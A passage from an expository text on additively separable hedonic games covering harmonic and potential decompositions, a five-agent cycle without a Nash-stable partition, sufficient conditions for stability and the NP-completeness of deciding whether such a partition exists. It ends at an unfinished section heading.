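The payments that stabilized that game work by removing the skew part. If each pair splits its joint value equally, both members receive $s_{ij}$.

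With only two agents, the relative sizes of the symmetric part $s$ and the skew part $k$ determine whether a Nash-stable partition exists. The agents value each other at $s + k$ and $s - k$, which have opposite signs exactly when $|k| > |s|$. In that case, no partition is stable because one agent wants to join the other, who wants to be alone. Otherwise, a stable partition exists.

### Potential games and harmonic games

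Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove that every finite strategic game can be written uniquely as the sum of three parts. The potential part behaves like a game in which all players share one goal. The harmonic part contains the conflicts that make players cycle through strategies. The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that a player's own choice cannot change, so it does not affect equilibria.

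In a harmonic game, the potential part is zero. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of strategies, the amounts that players would gain or lose from each switch they could make alone add up to zero. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic.

In the room game, this split matches the split of the valuations. A symmetric valuation gives a potential game, as the function $\Phi$ shows. To check that a purely skew valuation gives a harmonic game, hold everyone but agent $i$ in place and let $i$ try all $n$ rooms. Each of the others is in exactly one room, so $i$'s utilities across the rooms add up to the sum of all its values,

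$$V_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_i(j).$$

The gains and losses from $i$'s possible switches therefore add up to $V_i - n u_i$, where $u_i$ is $i$'s current utility. The sum of this quantity over all agents is zero whichever coalitions they are in, because each pair's two values cancel in both the sum of the $V_i$ and the sum of the $u_i$.

The opening example of Candogan and colleagues has the same structure, with two roads in place of $n$ rooms. Driver $s$ loses 2 for each of the other drivers, $d_1$ and $d_2$, on its road, while neither of them cares about $s$. Driver $d_1$ gets −1 if it shares a road with $d_2$, and $d_2$ then gets 1. The valuations split as follows:

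| Pair | Values | Symmetric part | Skew part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s, d_1$ | −2, 0 | −1 | −1, 1 |
| $s, d_2$ | −2, 0 | −1 | −1, 1 |
| $d_1, d_2$ | −1, 1 | 0 | −1, 1 |

The symmetric part alone has a stable outcome, in which $s$ takes one road and $d_1$ and $d_2$ share the other. In the full game, $d_2$ keeps following $d_1$ from road to road, whichever road $s$ takes, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium.

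Candogan and colleagues also prove that every player in a harmonic game is indifferent between all its strategies at a pure Nash equilibrium. No player gains by switching at an equilibrium, and since all gains and losses add up to zero, no player loses by switching either. They conclude that almost all harmonic games have no pure equilibrium, because so many exact ties would occur only by coincidence.

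It follows that a purely skew hedonic game has a Nash-stable partition if and only if each agent's values add up to zero. If they do, the grand coalition is Nash-stable, because each agent gets 0 there and would get 0 alone. Conversely, at a Nash-stable partition each agent must be indifferent between all $n$ rooms. If a room is empty, it is worth 0 to every agent. Otherwise every agent is alone, and each agent's own room is worth 0 to that agent. In both cases all the rooms are worth 0 to every agent, so $V_i = 0$.

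The two-agent game fails this test, but some purely skew games pass it. In one such game, three agents are arranged in a circle, and each values the next agent at 1 and the previous one at −1. These values cancel in the grand coalition, so no agent gains by leaving. But if agent 1 instead valued agent 3 at −1.1 and agent 3 valued agent 1 at 1.1, agent 1 would leave and no partition would be Nash-stable.

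Candogan and colleagues show that choosing all strategies with equal probability is an equilibrium in every harmonic game, including the room game. In matching pennies, a mediator cannot improve on this by drawing a pair of rooms from a lottery and telling each agent only its own room. Both agents have no reason to disobey the mediator only if all four combinations of rooms are equally likely, which gives the same result as two independent coin tosses.

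*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds on this decomposition to define a measure that is zero exactly when a game is harmonic. However, the relative size of the two parts does not determine whether a Nash-stable partition exists. The game with three agents in a circle has a Nash-stable partition even though it is purely skew, and the next game has none even though it can be almost perfectly symmetric.

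### Five agents who like their neighbours

In the two-agent game, one agent likes the other and is disliked in return. But a game can lack a stable partition even when all liking and disliking is mutual. Sung and Dimitrov (2008), in *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games*, credit a five-agent example to Bogomolnaia and Jackson.

Agents 1 to 5 sit in a circle, so agent 1 comes after agent 5. Each agent values the next one at $w$ and the previous one at $z$, where $w > z > 0$. It values each of the other two at $-(w + z + 1)$, so one disliked companion outweighs both neighbours together.

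No partition of these agents is individually stable. Since every Nash-stable partition is individually stable, none is Nash-stable either. The proof has two cases.

First, suppose some coalition contains two agents who are not neighbours. Each of the two has a utility of at most

$$w + z - (w + z + 1) = -1,$$

so either would gain at least 1 by going off alone, which a veto on joining cannot prevent. This case covers every coalition of three or more agents, since three agents in a circle of five cannot all be neighbours of one another.

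In the second case, every coalition is a single agent or a pair of neighbours. Five is odd, so at least one agent is alone. We can number the agents so that agent 5 is alone and is agent 4's favourite neighbour. Agent 4 is either alone with utility 0 or paired with agent 3 with utility $z$. Joining agent 5 would give it $w$, which is more in either case. Agent 5's utility would rise from 0 to $z$, so it has no reason to refuse.

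Five agents have 52 possible partitions, and these two cases cover all of them:

| Kind of partition | Number | A move that nobody vetoes | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-neighbours share a coalition | 41 | one of them goes off alone | at least 1 |
| Everyone is alone | 1 | any agent joins the next one | $w$ |
| One pair of neighbours, such as $\{1,2\}$ | 5 | 3 joins 4 | $w$ |
| Two pairs of neighbours, such as $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ | 5 | 4 joins 5 | $w - z$ |

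The same moves show that the game has no core-stable partition, because in each row every agent in the coalition that forms is better off than before.

In this game, neighbours like each other, and agents who are not neighbours dislike each other by the same amount. The only asymmetry is that one agent in each pair of neighbours likes the other slightly more. Mutual liking and disliking therefore does not guarantee a Nash-stable partition when the values are unequal.

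The difference between $w$ and $z$ can be arbitrarily small. In one version of the game, Sung and Dimitrov use 18 and 17, so the symmetric part is 17.5 and the skew part only 0.5 for each pair of neighbours. With two agents, a symmetric part larger than the skew part guarantees a stable partition. This game has no stable partition, even though the symmetric part is larger in every pair.

A small difference between $w$ and $z$ matters because the symmetric part leaves the agents with a tie. If $w$ and $z$ were equal, agent 4 in the partition $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5\}$ would be indifferent between agents 3 and 5, and the partition would be Nash-stable. With $w$ larger than $z$, agent 4 leaves 3 for 5. Agent 3 is then alone, so 2 leaves 1 to join it. Then 5 leaves 4 for 1, 3 leaves 2 for 4, and 1 leaves 5 for 2, which restores the original partition. At each step only one agent can gain by moving,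 so if agents make such moves one at a time, they repeat this cycle forever.

Each of these moves raises the mover's utility by $w - z$ and its new partner's by $z$, and lowers its old partner's by $w$. These changes cancel, so welfare stays at $2(w + z)$. The mover's gain comes entirely from the skew part, which breaks every tie in the same direction around the circle.

The abandoned partner would object to each of these departures. If agents could veto leaving rather than joining, agent 3 could stop agent 4 from leaving, and $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5\}$ would be contractually Nash-stable. Either kind of veto is enough for stability in the two-agent game, but a veto on joining does not help here because the agent who is alone wants to be joined.

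In *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, Aziz and Brandl (2012) obtain stable partitions from a form of mutual liking, but only together with another condition, top responsiveness. Under top responsiveness, an agent judges a coalition first by the best group of companions it could choose from the members. Agent 1 would then prefer $\{1,2,3\}$ to being alone, because that coalition contains agent 2. In the five-agent game, agent 1 prefers being alone because the coalition also contains agent 3.

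The instability also depends on one agent being left over when the others pair up. Sung and Dimitrov add a sixth agent. It and agent 1 value each other at $z$, and there is mutual dislike between the sixth agent and each of the other four. The partition that pairs agent 1 with the sixth agent, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5 is Nash-stable, because any agent that joined another pair would be with someone it dislikes. Removing agent 5 from the original game instead makes the partition $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$ Nash-stable. Because adding or removing one agent can determine whether a stable partition exists, Sung and Dimitrov use both the two-agent and the five-agent game as building blocks in their proofs that deciding whether one exists is hard.

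### How often asymmetric games are unstable

An asymmetric game can lack a Nash-stable partition, but not all do. Bullinger and Kraiczy study how often games lack one by drawing every value $v_i(j)$ independently from the same distribution. Because $v_i(j)$ and $v_j(i)$ are independent, practically every game is asymmetric when the distribution is continuous.

If the average value is positive, the probability that the grand coalition is Nash-stable approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Suppose the values are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.2, so that they average 0.1. In a game of 1,000 agents, each agent's utility in the grand coalition then averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 20. An agent would want to leave only if its utility were below zero, which is very unlikely because zero is about five standard deviations below the average.

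When values are instead drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, two agents' values for each other have opposite signs half the time, so half of two-agent games have no Nash-stable partition. Bullinger and Kraiczy prove that the probability that a Nash-stable partition exists tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

A rough count suggests why. Suppose $n$ agents form $m$ coalitions of similar size. An agent wants to stay only if its own coalition is the best of the $m$ and is also better than being alone, which has a probability of about $(1 - 2^{-m})/m$. The agents' values are independent, so the probability that all of them want to stay is about this number to the power $n$. There are roughly $m^n/m!$ ways to form the coalitions, so the expected number of stable partitions is about

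$$\frac{m^n}{m!} \left(\frac{1 - 2^{-m}}{m}\right)^n = \frac{(1 - 2^{-m})^n}{m!}.$$

The numerator is tiny when there are few coalitions and many agents, because some agent will almost certainly prefer to be alone, and the denominator is huge when there are many coalitions. Bullinger and Kraiczy's proof also uses counting, but with much more careful estimates.

Requiring consent for moves changes the result. For the same random games, Bullinger and Kraiczy give an efficient algorithm that, with probability approaching 1, finds a partition that is both individually stable and contractually Nash-stable. The algorithm first groups agents who value each other highly, then merges these groups into larger coalitions, and finally adds the remaining agents. The first step gives the grouped agents enough utility that they do not want to be alone. The merging makes each coalition large enough to contain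 at least one member who would veto any given newcomer and one who would veto any given departure. Coalition sizes still grow only logarithmically in $n$. Large random games of this kind therefore rarely resemble the five-agent game, where letting members veto newcomers does not help. Most of them have no Nash-stable partition only because agents can move without anyone's consent.

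## Conditions other than symmetry that guarantee stability

Symmetry is a strict requirement. In a game with 100 agents, the two agents in each of the 4,950 pairs must assign each other exactly the same value. Several weaker conditions also guarantee a stable partition, although some do so only when moves need consent.

### Agents who measure utility in different units

An agent in a hedonic game only compares coalitions with one another, so multiplying all its values by the same positive number does not change its behaviour. Suppose every agent $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$ such that

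$$\frac{v_i(j)}{w_i} = \frac{v_j(i)}{w_j} \quad \text{for every pair.}$$

Suppose each agent $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$ such that $v_i(j)/w_i = v_j(i)/w_j$ for every pair of agents, where $v_i(j)$ is the value $i$ assigns to $j$. Dividing each agent's values by its weight then gives a symmetric game with the same preferences. The sum of these ratios over all pairs that share a coalition is a weighted potential, because agent $i$'s move changes the sum by $i$'s gain divided by $w_i$. No other additively separable game has a weighted potential, because dividing each agent's utility by its weight would make the potential exact, and only symmetric additively separable games have an exact potential.

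For example, take the three-agent game with $v(a,b) = 3$, $v(b,c) = 2$ and $v(a,c) = -4$, and multiply the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ by 1, 2 and 3:

| | Value for $a$ | Value for $b$ | Value for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent $a$ | – | 3 | −4 |
| Agent $b$ | 6 | – | 4 |
| Agent $c$ | −12 | 6 | – |

The only Nash-stable partition is still $\{a,b\},\{c\}$, but it no longer has the highest welfare. Its welfare is 9, while that of $\{a\},\{b,c\}$ is 10. Starting from $\{a\},\{b,c\}$, $b$ raises its utility from 4 to 6 by leaving $c$ to join $a$, but $c$ loses more than $a$ and $b$ gain together. Rescaled symmetry therefore guarantees a stable partition but not a price of stability of 1.

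There is a way to test for rescaled symmetry without guessing the weights. First, the two values in each pair must have the same sign or both be zero. Second, for every cycle of agents, multiplying the values in one direction must give the same result as multiplying them in the other:

$$v_1(2)\,v_2(3)\cdots v_k(1) = v_1(k)\,v_k(k-1)\cdots v_2(1).$$

If suitable weights exist, both products contain every agent's weight exactly once, so they agree. Conversely, if the test succeeds, one can construct the weights by giving some agent the weight 1 and working outwards, setting $w_j = w_i\,v_j(i)/v_i(j)$ for each new agent $j$. The second condition ensures that different routes to the same agent give it the same weight. In the table, the products are $3 \cdot 4 \cdot (-12) = -144$ and $(-4) \cdot 6 \cdot 6 = -144$. When no value is zero, checking cycles of three agents is enough, because longer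 cycles split into triangles.

The five-agent game in which each agent values the next at 18 and the previous one at 17 fails the test. The product of the values around the circle is $18^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$ in one direction and $17^5 = 1{,}419{,}857$ in the other, so no choice of units for the agents' values makes the game symmetric.

A game that fails the test can still have a stable partition. If $c$ valued $b$ at 5.9 instead of 6 in the table above, the products would be −144 and −141.6, so the game would fail. But $c$ would rank its four possible coalitions in the same order, so the agents would make the same moves and $\{a,b\},\{c\}$ would remain stable.

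### Values for larger groups

In the class of games that Suksompong calls subset-neutral, every group $S$ of agents has a number $g(S)$, which is the same for all its members. An agent's utility is the sum of these numbers over all the groups inside its coalition that contain it:

$$u_i(C) = \sum_{S \subseteq C,\; i \in S} g(S).$$

Suksompong gives the example of a police department whose chief forms teams within each subdivision. An officer's utility is the total value of the teams that the officer works in, and a team of three can add to or subtract from the value of its pairs. Symmetric additively separable games are the special case in which only pairs have nonzero values.

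The potential adds up the numbers of all groups that are together:

$$\Phi(\pi) = \sum_{C \in \pi}\; \sum_{S \subseteq C} g(S).$$

When agent $i$ leaves a coalition, the sum $\Phi$ loses exactly the numbers for the groups that contain $i$, which add up to the utility $i$ had there. When $i$ joins another coalition, $\Phi$ gains $i$'s new utility in the same way. So $\Phi$ is an exact potential, and a Nash-stable partition exists.

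Suppose three agents have $g = 1$ for each pair, $g = -10$ for all three together and $g = 0$ for each agent alone. Each agent gets 1 in a pair, 0 alone and 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 in the group of three. No additively separable game can represent these preferences, which come from Aziz and Savani's three-agent example. $\Phi$ is 0 when everyone is alone, 1 when there is a pair and −7 when all three are together, so the three partitions with a pair maximize $\Phi$ and are Nash-stable.

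Agents who all rank coalitions by size in the same way also fit this class. In Suksompong's example, a teacher assigns different amounts of work to groups of different sizes, and the students care only about how much work they have to do.

Agents must share the same number for each group. If each agent could have its own, every hedonic game would fit the formula, including those without a stable partition.

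Subset-neutral games are the only hedonic games with an exact potential that depends only on the partition. Given such a potential, let $P(C)$ be its value when the members of $C$ are together and everyone else is alone. An agent $i$ who is alone gains $P(C) - P(C \setminus \{i\})$ by joining the rest of $C$. We can always write $P(C)$ as a sum of numbers $g(S)$ over the groups $S$ inside $C$, choosing the numbers for small groups first. The agent's gain is then the sum of $g(S)$ over the groups that include $i$, as in the definition above.

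The five-agent game is not subset-neutral either. Each agent there prefers being in a pair with the next agent to being in a pair with the previous one. In a subset-neutral game, this would require

$$g(\{1,2\}) < g(\{2,3\}) < g(\{3,4\}) < g(\{4,5\}) < g(\{5,1\}) < g(\{1,2\}),$$

which is impossible. This argument uses only the agents' rankings, so changing the numbers without changing the rankings would not help.

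One might expect an even stronger guarantee when all members of a coalition get the same utility from it. Suksompong shows that this is not enough for Nash stability, with three agents who all rank coalitions in this order, from best to worst:

$$\{1,2\},\ \{1\},\ \{2\},\ \{1,2,3\},\ \{1,3\},\ \{2,3\},\ \{3\}.$$

Agent 3 always prefers company to being alone, but agents 1 and 2 would each rather be alone than in any coalition with agent 3. Therefore, as in the undesired guest game, no partition is Nash-stable.

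Games with a common ranking always have a partition that is both core-stable and individually stable. Repeatedly forming the highest-ranked coalition among the remaining agents, and choosing the largest if several are tied, produces such a partition. In the example, this gives $\{1,2\},\{3\}$. Caskurlu and Eser prove in *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* that these games also have a partition that is both contractually Nash-stable and Pareto optimal.

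### When agents agree on who is good company

Burani and Zwicker (2003), in *Coalition formation games with separable preferences*, looked for conditions that guarantee both Nash stability and core stability. Symmetry alone does not, as the six-agent game without a core-stable partition shows. They found that it is enough if each agent $i$ makes a fixed contribution $a_i$, positive or negative, to every relationship it is in, so that

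$$v(i,j) = a_i + a_j.$$

The six-agent game does not have this form. If it did, $v(1,2) + v(3,4)$ and $v(2,3) + v(1,4)$ would both equal the sum of the contributions of agents 1 to 4, but the first is 12 and the second is −28.

Burani and Zwicker then replaced these numbers with weaker conditions on the agents' rankings, and called preferences that satisfy them "descending separable". Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, lists six such conditions. Three of them concern how an agent's opinions of single companions carry over to larger groups, and they hold in every additively separable game. The other three require the agents to have a common order, from first to last, such that:

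- every agent likes a higher-ranked companion at least as much as a lower-ranked one;
- if an agent likes joining some group at least as much as being alone, so does every higher-ranked agent outside the group;
- if a coalition contains two agents and the lower-ranked one likes it at least as much as being alone, so does the higher-ranked one.

The second and third conditions must also hold with "more than" in place of "at least as much as".

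The stable partition in their proof is called the top-segment partition. One starts a coalition with the first agent and goes down the order, adding each agent that likes the growing coalition at least as much as being alone. The first agent that would rather be alone stays alone, and so does every agent after it.

The conditions allow asymmetric valuations, as in this game:

| | Value for 1 | Value for 2 | Value for 3 |
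|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | −2 | – |

Agent 2 is willing to join agent 1, but agent 3 would get −3 with the two of them, so the top-segment partition is $\{1,2\},\{3\}$. It is Nash-stable because joining agent 3 would lower agent 1's utility from 4 to 3 and agent 2's from 3 to 1.

This game has none of the potentials described so far, because agent 1 can chase agent 3 forever, as in the run-and-chase game, while agent 2 stays alone. The agents may therefore never reach a stable partition through arbitrary improving moves, even though one exists.

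The proof of Nash stability compares the agents directly. The last agent to join the top segment likes it at least as much as being alone, so every other member does too. A member that likes an agent outside the segment likes each fellow member at least as much, so it would rather stay. The first agent left out dislikes at least one member of the segment, and so dislikes everyone ranked below that member. The same holds for all later agents, so none of them wants to pair up with another lone agent, and by the second condition none wants to join the segment.

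This argument needs an assumption that is missing from Karakaya's version of the theorem. If the segment contains only the first agent, that agent may want to join another agent that doesn't want to be with it. For example, the two-agent run-and-chase game satisfies all six conditions if the chaser is ranked first, but it has no Nash-stable partition. The theorem holds if the second agent is willing to join the first, or if the first does not want to join the second.

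Karakaya uses the same partition to prove a stronger result. With the same proviso, the top-segment partition is strongly Nash-stable under descending separable preferences, meaning that no group of agents can all gain by moving at the same time, even if they join existing coalitions or swap places.

### Moves that need consent

A veto on joining makes stability easier to achieve but does not guarantee it, as the five-agent game shows. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, identify valuations for which a veto does guarantee stability. Their proof uses a simple fact about coalition sizes, which they call the Deviation Lemma.

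Suppose agents make $k$ moves, one at a time, leading from partition $\pi_0$ to partition $\pi_k$. In move $t$, the mover leaves a coalition that had $a_t$ members including the mover, and ends up in one that has $b_t$ members including the mover. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} (b_t - a_t) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} \bigl(|\pi_k(i)| - |\pi_0(i)|\bigr).$$

Both sides equal the total change in the number of pairs of agents that share a coalition. The mover loses $a_t - 1$ companions and gains $b_t - 1$, so each move changes the number of pairs by $b_t - a_t$, and the left-hand side sums these changes. The right-hand side gives the same total because adding up all agents' companions counts each pair twice.

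With $n$ agents, the number of pairs that share a coalition is always between 0 and $n(n-1)/2$. So the sum on the left never falls below $-n(n-1)/2$, however many moves the agents make. The lemma holds for any moves, whether or not they benefit anyone.

Now suppose the agents' values include at most one number that is not negative, say $x$, and members can veto newcomers. Every member of the coalition that the mover joins must value the mover at $x$, since otherwise that member would object. Each agent left behind loses at most $x$. If $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which an agent can gain from a move, welfare $W$ changes by at least

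$$\Delta + x(b_t - 1) - x(a_t - 1) = \Delta + x(b_t - a_t).$$

An agent's move can lower total welfare even when the agent itself gains. Suppose all values are 1 or −1, and agent 1 is in a coalition with three agents who all like it. Agent 1 likes one of them and dislikes the other two, so its utility is −1 and it gains 1 by going off alone. The other three each lose 1, so welfare falls by 2.

Such losses cannot continue indefinitely, because they require agents to keep moving from larger to smaller coalitions. Adding up the changes over all $k$ moves and applying the lemma gives

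$$W(\pi_k) - W(\pi_0) \geq k\Delta - x\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If no value is below $-y$, welfare is always between $-n(n-1)y$ and $n(n-1)x$. The number of moves is therefore at most

$$k \leq \frac{(2y + 3x)\,n(n-1)}{2\Delta}.$$

For ten agents with values of 1 and −1, this is 225 moves, whatever the starting partition.

Under these conditions, the agents always reach an individually stable partition. The conditions allow any number of different negative values. The result covers games in which agents divide the others into friends and enemies, including those in which a single friend outweighs any number of enemies or a single enemy outweighs any number of friends. It does not cover the five-agent game because that game has two positive values.

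When agents' valuations of each other take only two values, both nonnegative, agents may keep moving forever even if a stable partition exists. Brandt and colleagues give an example with three agents in a circle, each of whom values the next at 1 and the previous one at 0. From $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, agent 2 joins agent 3, then agent 3 joins agent 1, and then agent 1 joins agent 2, which restores the original partition. No agent objects to being joined, because no valuation is negative. The grand coalition is Nash-stable, but these moves never reach it.

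If agents can veto departures instead of arrivals, the same argument works for valuations with at most one value that is not positive. Without this restriction, a contractually Nash-stable partition may not exist. Brandt and colleagues use a four-agent example from Sung and Dimitrov:

| | Value for 1 | Value for 2 | Value for 3 | Value for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | −4 | – | 0 | 1 |
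| Agent 3 | 0 | −4 | – | 1 |
| Agent 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | – |

Suppose agents 1 and 4 are together. Agent 4 wants to leave, but agent 1 vetoes this. Agent 3 then joins them and gains 1, which lowers agent 1's utility to −3. Agent 1 leaves, and neither of the others objects because neither values agent 1 positively. Agent 2 can then displace agent 3 in the same way, and agent 1 can displace agent 2.

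Brandt and colleagues also consider moves decided by a joint vote of the two affected coalitions. A player may move if at least as many members of these coalitions favour the move as oppose it. In a game with at most two distinct values, every sequence of such moves ends.

### Agents who care about the mix of types

Potentials also exist for some games in which utilities are not sums, such as the bakers and millers game, where each agent wants to be with members of the other trade. Alimi and colleagues cover this game and others with any number of types, as long as every agent cares only about its own type's share of its coalition.

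Let coalition $C$ have $n_C$ members, of whom $n_C^1$ belong to type 1, $n_C^2$ to type 2, and so on up to type $q$. The potential is

$$\Phi(\pi) = \sum_{C \in \pi} \log \frac{n_C!}{n_C^1!\, n_C^2! \cdots n_C^q!}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to line up the members of $C$ if members of the same type look identical. For example, two bakers and a miller can line up in three ways, and three bakers in only one. For large coalitions, the logarithm is close to the coalition's size times the Shannon entropy of its mix of types, a standard measure of variety.

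Suppose an agent of type $t$ moves from coalition $A$ to coalition $B$. Before the move, $A$ has $n_A$ members including the mover and $B$ has $n_B$, and $n_A^t$ and $n_B^t$ of them are of type $t$. Most of the factorials cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta\Phi = \log \frac{n_B + 1}{n_B^t + 1} - \log \frac{n_A}{n_A^t}.$$

Each fraction is a coalition's size divided by the number of its members who share the mover's type, including the mover. An agent who wants variety prefers a higher ratio, so the potential rises whenever such an agent gains by moving.

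In an example from Alimi and colleagues, one location has five bakers and seven millers, and another has three of each. A baker at the second location has one miller per baker there and would have 7/6 after moving to the first. If agents of the same type are interchangeable, the agents at the two locations can be lined up in $792 \times 20 = 15{,}840$ ways before the move and $1{,}716 \times 10 = 17{,}160$ ways after it. The potential rises by the logarithm of the ratio of these counts, 13/12.

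This potential always lies between 0 and $n \log q$, and each improving move raises it by at least $1/(n^2+1)$, so any sequence of improving moves ends after at most about $n^3 \log q$ moves. For the 18 bakers and millers in the example, the limit is about 4,000.

If all agents prefer their own type instead, the potential falls with every improving move, and the same argument applies. But the agents must either all seek variety or all avoid it. If one baker seeks variety and one miller avoids it, the baker will keep joining the miller and the miller will keep leaving. The result still holds when some agents can use only certain locations. For bakers and millers, this answered an open question about whether the game with restricted locations has a potential.

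### Averages instead of sums

In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is the average of its values over all members of its coalition, counting itself as 0:

$$u_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} v_i(j).$$

The bakers and millers game is a fractional hedonic game with symmetric values. Two agents value each other at 1 if they have different trades and at 0 otherwise, so each agent's average value for its coalition is the share of members who have the other trade. As in additively separable games, the grand coalition is Nash-stable if no value is negative.

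With both positive and negative values, symmetry no longer guarantees a Nash-stable partition. Four agents are enough to show this:

| Pair | Value to each of the two |
|---|---|
| $a, b$ and $a, c$ | 3 |
| $a, d$ | 1 |
| $b, d$ and $c, d$ | 0 |
| $b, c$ | −4 |

If $b$ and $c$ share a coalition, $b$ has a negative average and gains by leaving to be alone. If they are apart and neither is with $a$, then $a$ gets at most 1/2 and could get 3/2 by joining $b$ or $c$, at least one of which is alone. If $a$ is with only $b$ or only $c$, then $d$ has utility 0 and can get 1/3 by joining them. If $d$ is with $a$ and $b$, the average for $a$ is 4/3, so $a$ leaves to get 3/2 with $c$. Likewise, if $d$ is with $a$ and $c$, then $a$ leaves to join $b$. These cases cover all 15 partitions.

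Agent $a$ likes $d$, but less than it likes $b$ or $c$, so $d$ lowers $a$'s average. If utilities were sums, $a$ would get 4 with $b$ and $d$ but only 3 with $c$, and the partition $\{a,b,d\},\{c\}$ would be Nash-stable.

If $a$ could veto $d$'s arrival, the partition $\{a,b\},\{c\},\{d\}$ would be individually stable. But Felix Brandt, Martin Bullinger and Anaëlle Wilczynski showed in 2021 that some larger symmetric fractional games have no individually stable partition, even with such vetoes.

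Dividing a coalition's surplus equally among its members can cause the same kind of chase. Hasan and colleagues prove that two or three agents always have a Nash-stable partition under equal division, but four may not. In their four-agent example, each pair containing agent 1 has a surplus of 0.86 to 0.90, each trio containing agent 1 has a surplus of 0.24 to 0.28, and every other coalition of two or more has a negative surplus. An agent on its own gains by joining agent 1's pair, because it gets a share of about 0.09 instead of nothing. Agent 1 then leaves to join the remaining agent, with whom its share is at least 0.43.

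### Limits on coalition size

Many real groups have a minimum or maximum size. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of student project groups and hiking groups of four to seven people, and studies how such limits affect the stability guarantees for additively separable games.

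If the only restriction on coalitions is a maximum size, symmetric games still have a Nash-stable partition. Any allowed move that benefits the player who makes it raises total welfare and leads to another allowed partition, so an allowed partition with the highest total welfare is stable.

Limiting coalition size can remove stability guarantees that are trivial in asymmetric games without a limit. In the three-agent circle where each agent values the next at 1 and the previous at 0, only the grand coalition is stable. If coalitions can have at most two members, the grand coalition is not allowed, and the game does not even have an individually stable partition.

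If coalitions have a minimum size, the argument from welfare still works when agents are forbidden to leave a coalition if that would make it too small. Every symmetric game that has an allowed partition then has a Nash-stable one. If such moves are permitted, the argument fails because a move can lead to a partition that is not allowed.

Bullinger and colleagues show that limits on coalition size can rule out stability even in a symmetric game with no negative values. In their example, four agents must form coalitions of two or three members, so they can only form two pairs. One popular agent and each of the other three value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. In any partition into two pairs, either agent in the pair without the popular agent can join the other pair. The mover and the popular agent gain and nobody loses, although the agent left behind is now in a coalition of one,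 which is too small. So no allowed partition is even contractually individually stable.

For asymmetric games with a minimum size of two or more and a larger maximum, forbidding such departures guarantees only contractual individual stability. A partition with the highest welfare has this property, because a move that benefits the mover and hurts nobody raises welfare. But an individually stable partition may not exist. Suppose five agents in a circle each value the next at 1 and everyone else at 0, and groups must have two or three members, so the agents split into one group of each size. Some agent in the group of three always has its favourite in the group of two, so it gains by moving there, and nobody there objects. This creates a new group of three, and some agent in it can make the same kind of move.

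A minimum coalition size also allows agents in a Nash-stable partition to have negative utility. Without one, any such agent would leave to be alone, which gives 0. Suppose every agent values every other agent at −1 and the minimum size is two. If the agents form pairs, each has utility −1 and would get −2 by joining another pair. The partition is therefore Nash-stable, even though every agent would rather be alone.

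## The complexity of deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists

A game that meets none of these conditions may still have a Nash-stable partition. Deciding whether an additively separable hedonic game has one is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always gives the right answer. Trying every partition takes far too long in all but small games.

### Checking an answer and finding one

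An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^3$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ has 31 digits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP contains P, and most computer scientists believe NP is larger, though nobody has proved this.

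The problem of deciding whether a game has a Nash-stable partition is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed partition in polynomial time. Sung and Dimitrov show that this check can be done in about $n^3$ steps, but about $n^2$ additions are enough. For each agent, the computer takes the agent's value for each of the $n-1$ others and adds it to a total for that other agent's coalition. The partition is Nash-stable if, for every agent, the total for its own coalition is at least zero and at least as high as every other total. For 1,000 agents, this takes 999,000 additions, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

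To show that a problem is hard, one uses a reduction, which efficiently translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

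### From general to additive games

Ballester (2004), in *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, proved the first such results, showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether a hedonic game has a Nash-stable partition. The same holds for individually stable and core-stable partitions. These problems remain hard when agents care only about the size of their coalition. If all agents rank sizes the same way, a Nash-stable partition always exists, so the difficulty comes from agents who prefer different sizes.

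Ballester's result is about hedonic games in general, in which agents can have complicated preferences over whole coalitions. *Nash Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games Is NP-Hard* (Olsen, 2007) showed that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is still NP-complete in additively separable games, which are much simpler to describe.

According to Sung and Dimitrov, that proof is a reduction from the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum. Partition is hard only if the numbers are very large. For 100 numbers of at most 1,000 each, no sum exceeds 100,000, so a computer can go through the list and keep a table of all the sums it can reach. For numbers with 100 digits, the table would be far too long to compute. A reduction from Partition therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm for games in which agents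 rate one another on a scale from −10 to 10.

Sung and Dimitrov ruled it out in a 2010 journal article by proving that the problem is NP-complete in the strong sense, meaning that it stays NP-complete when no number in the input exceeds a fixed limit. In their games, every value is between −42 and 16.

### Turning a covering puzzle into a coalition game

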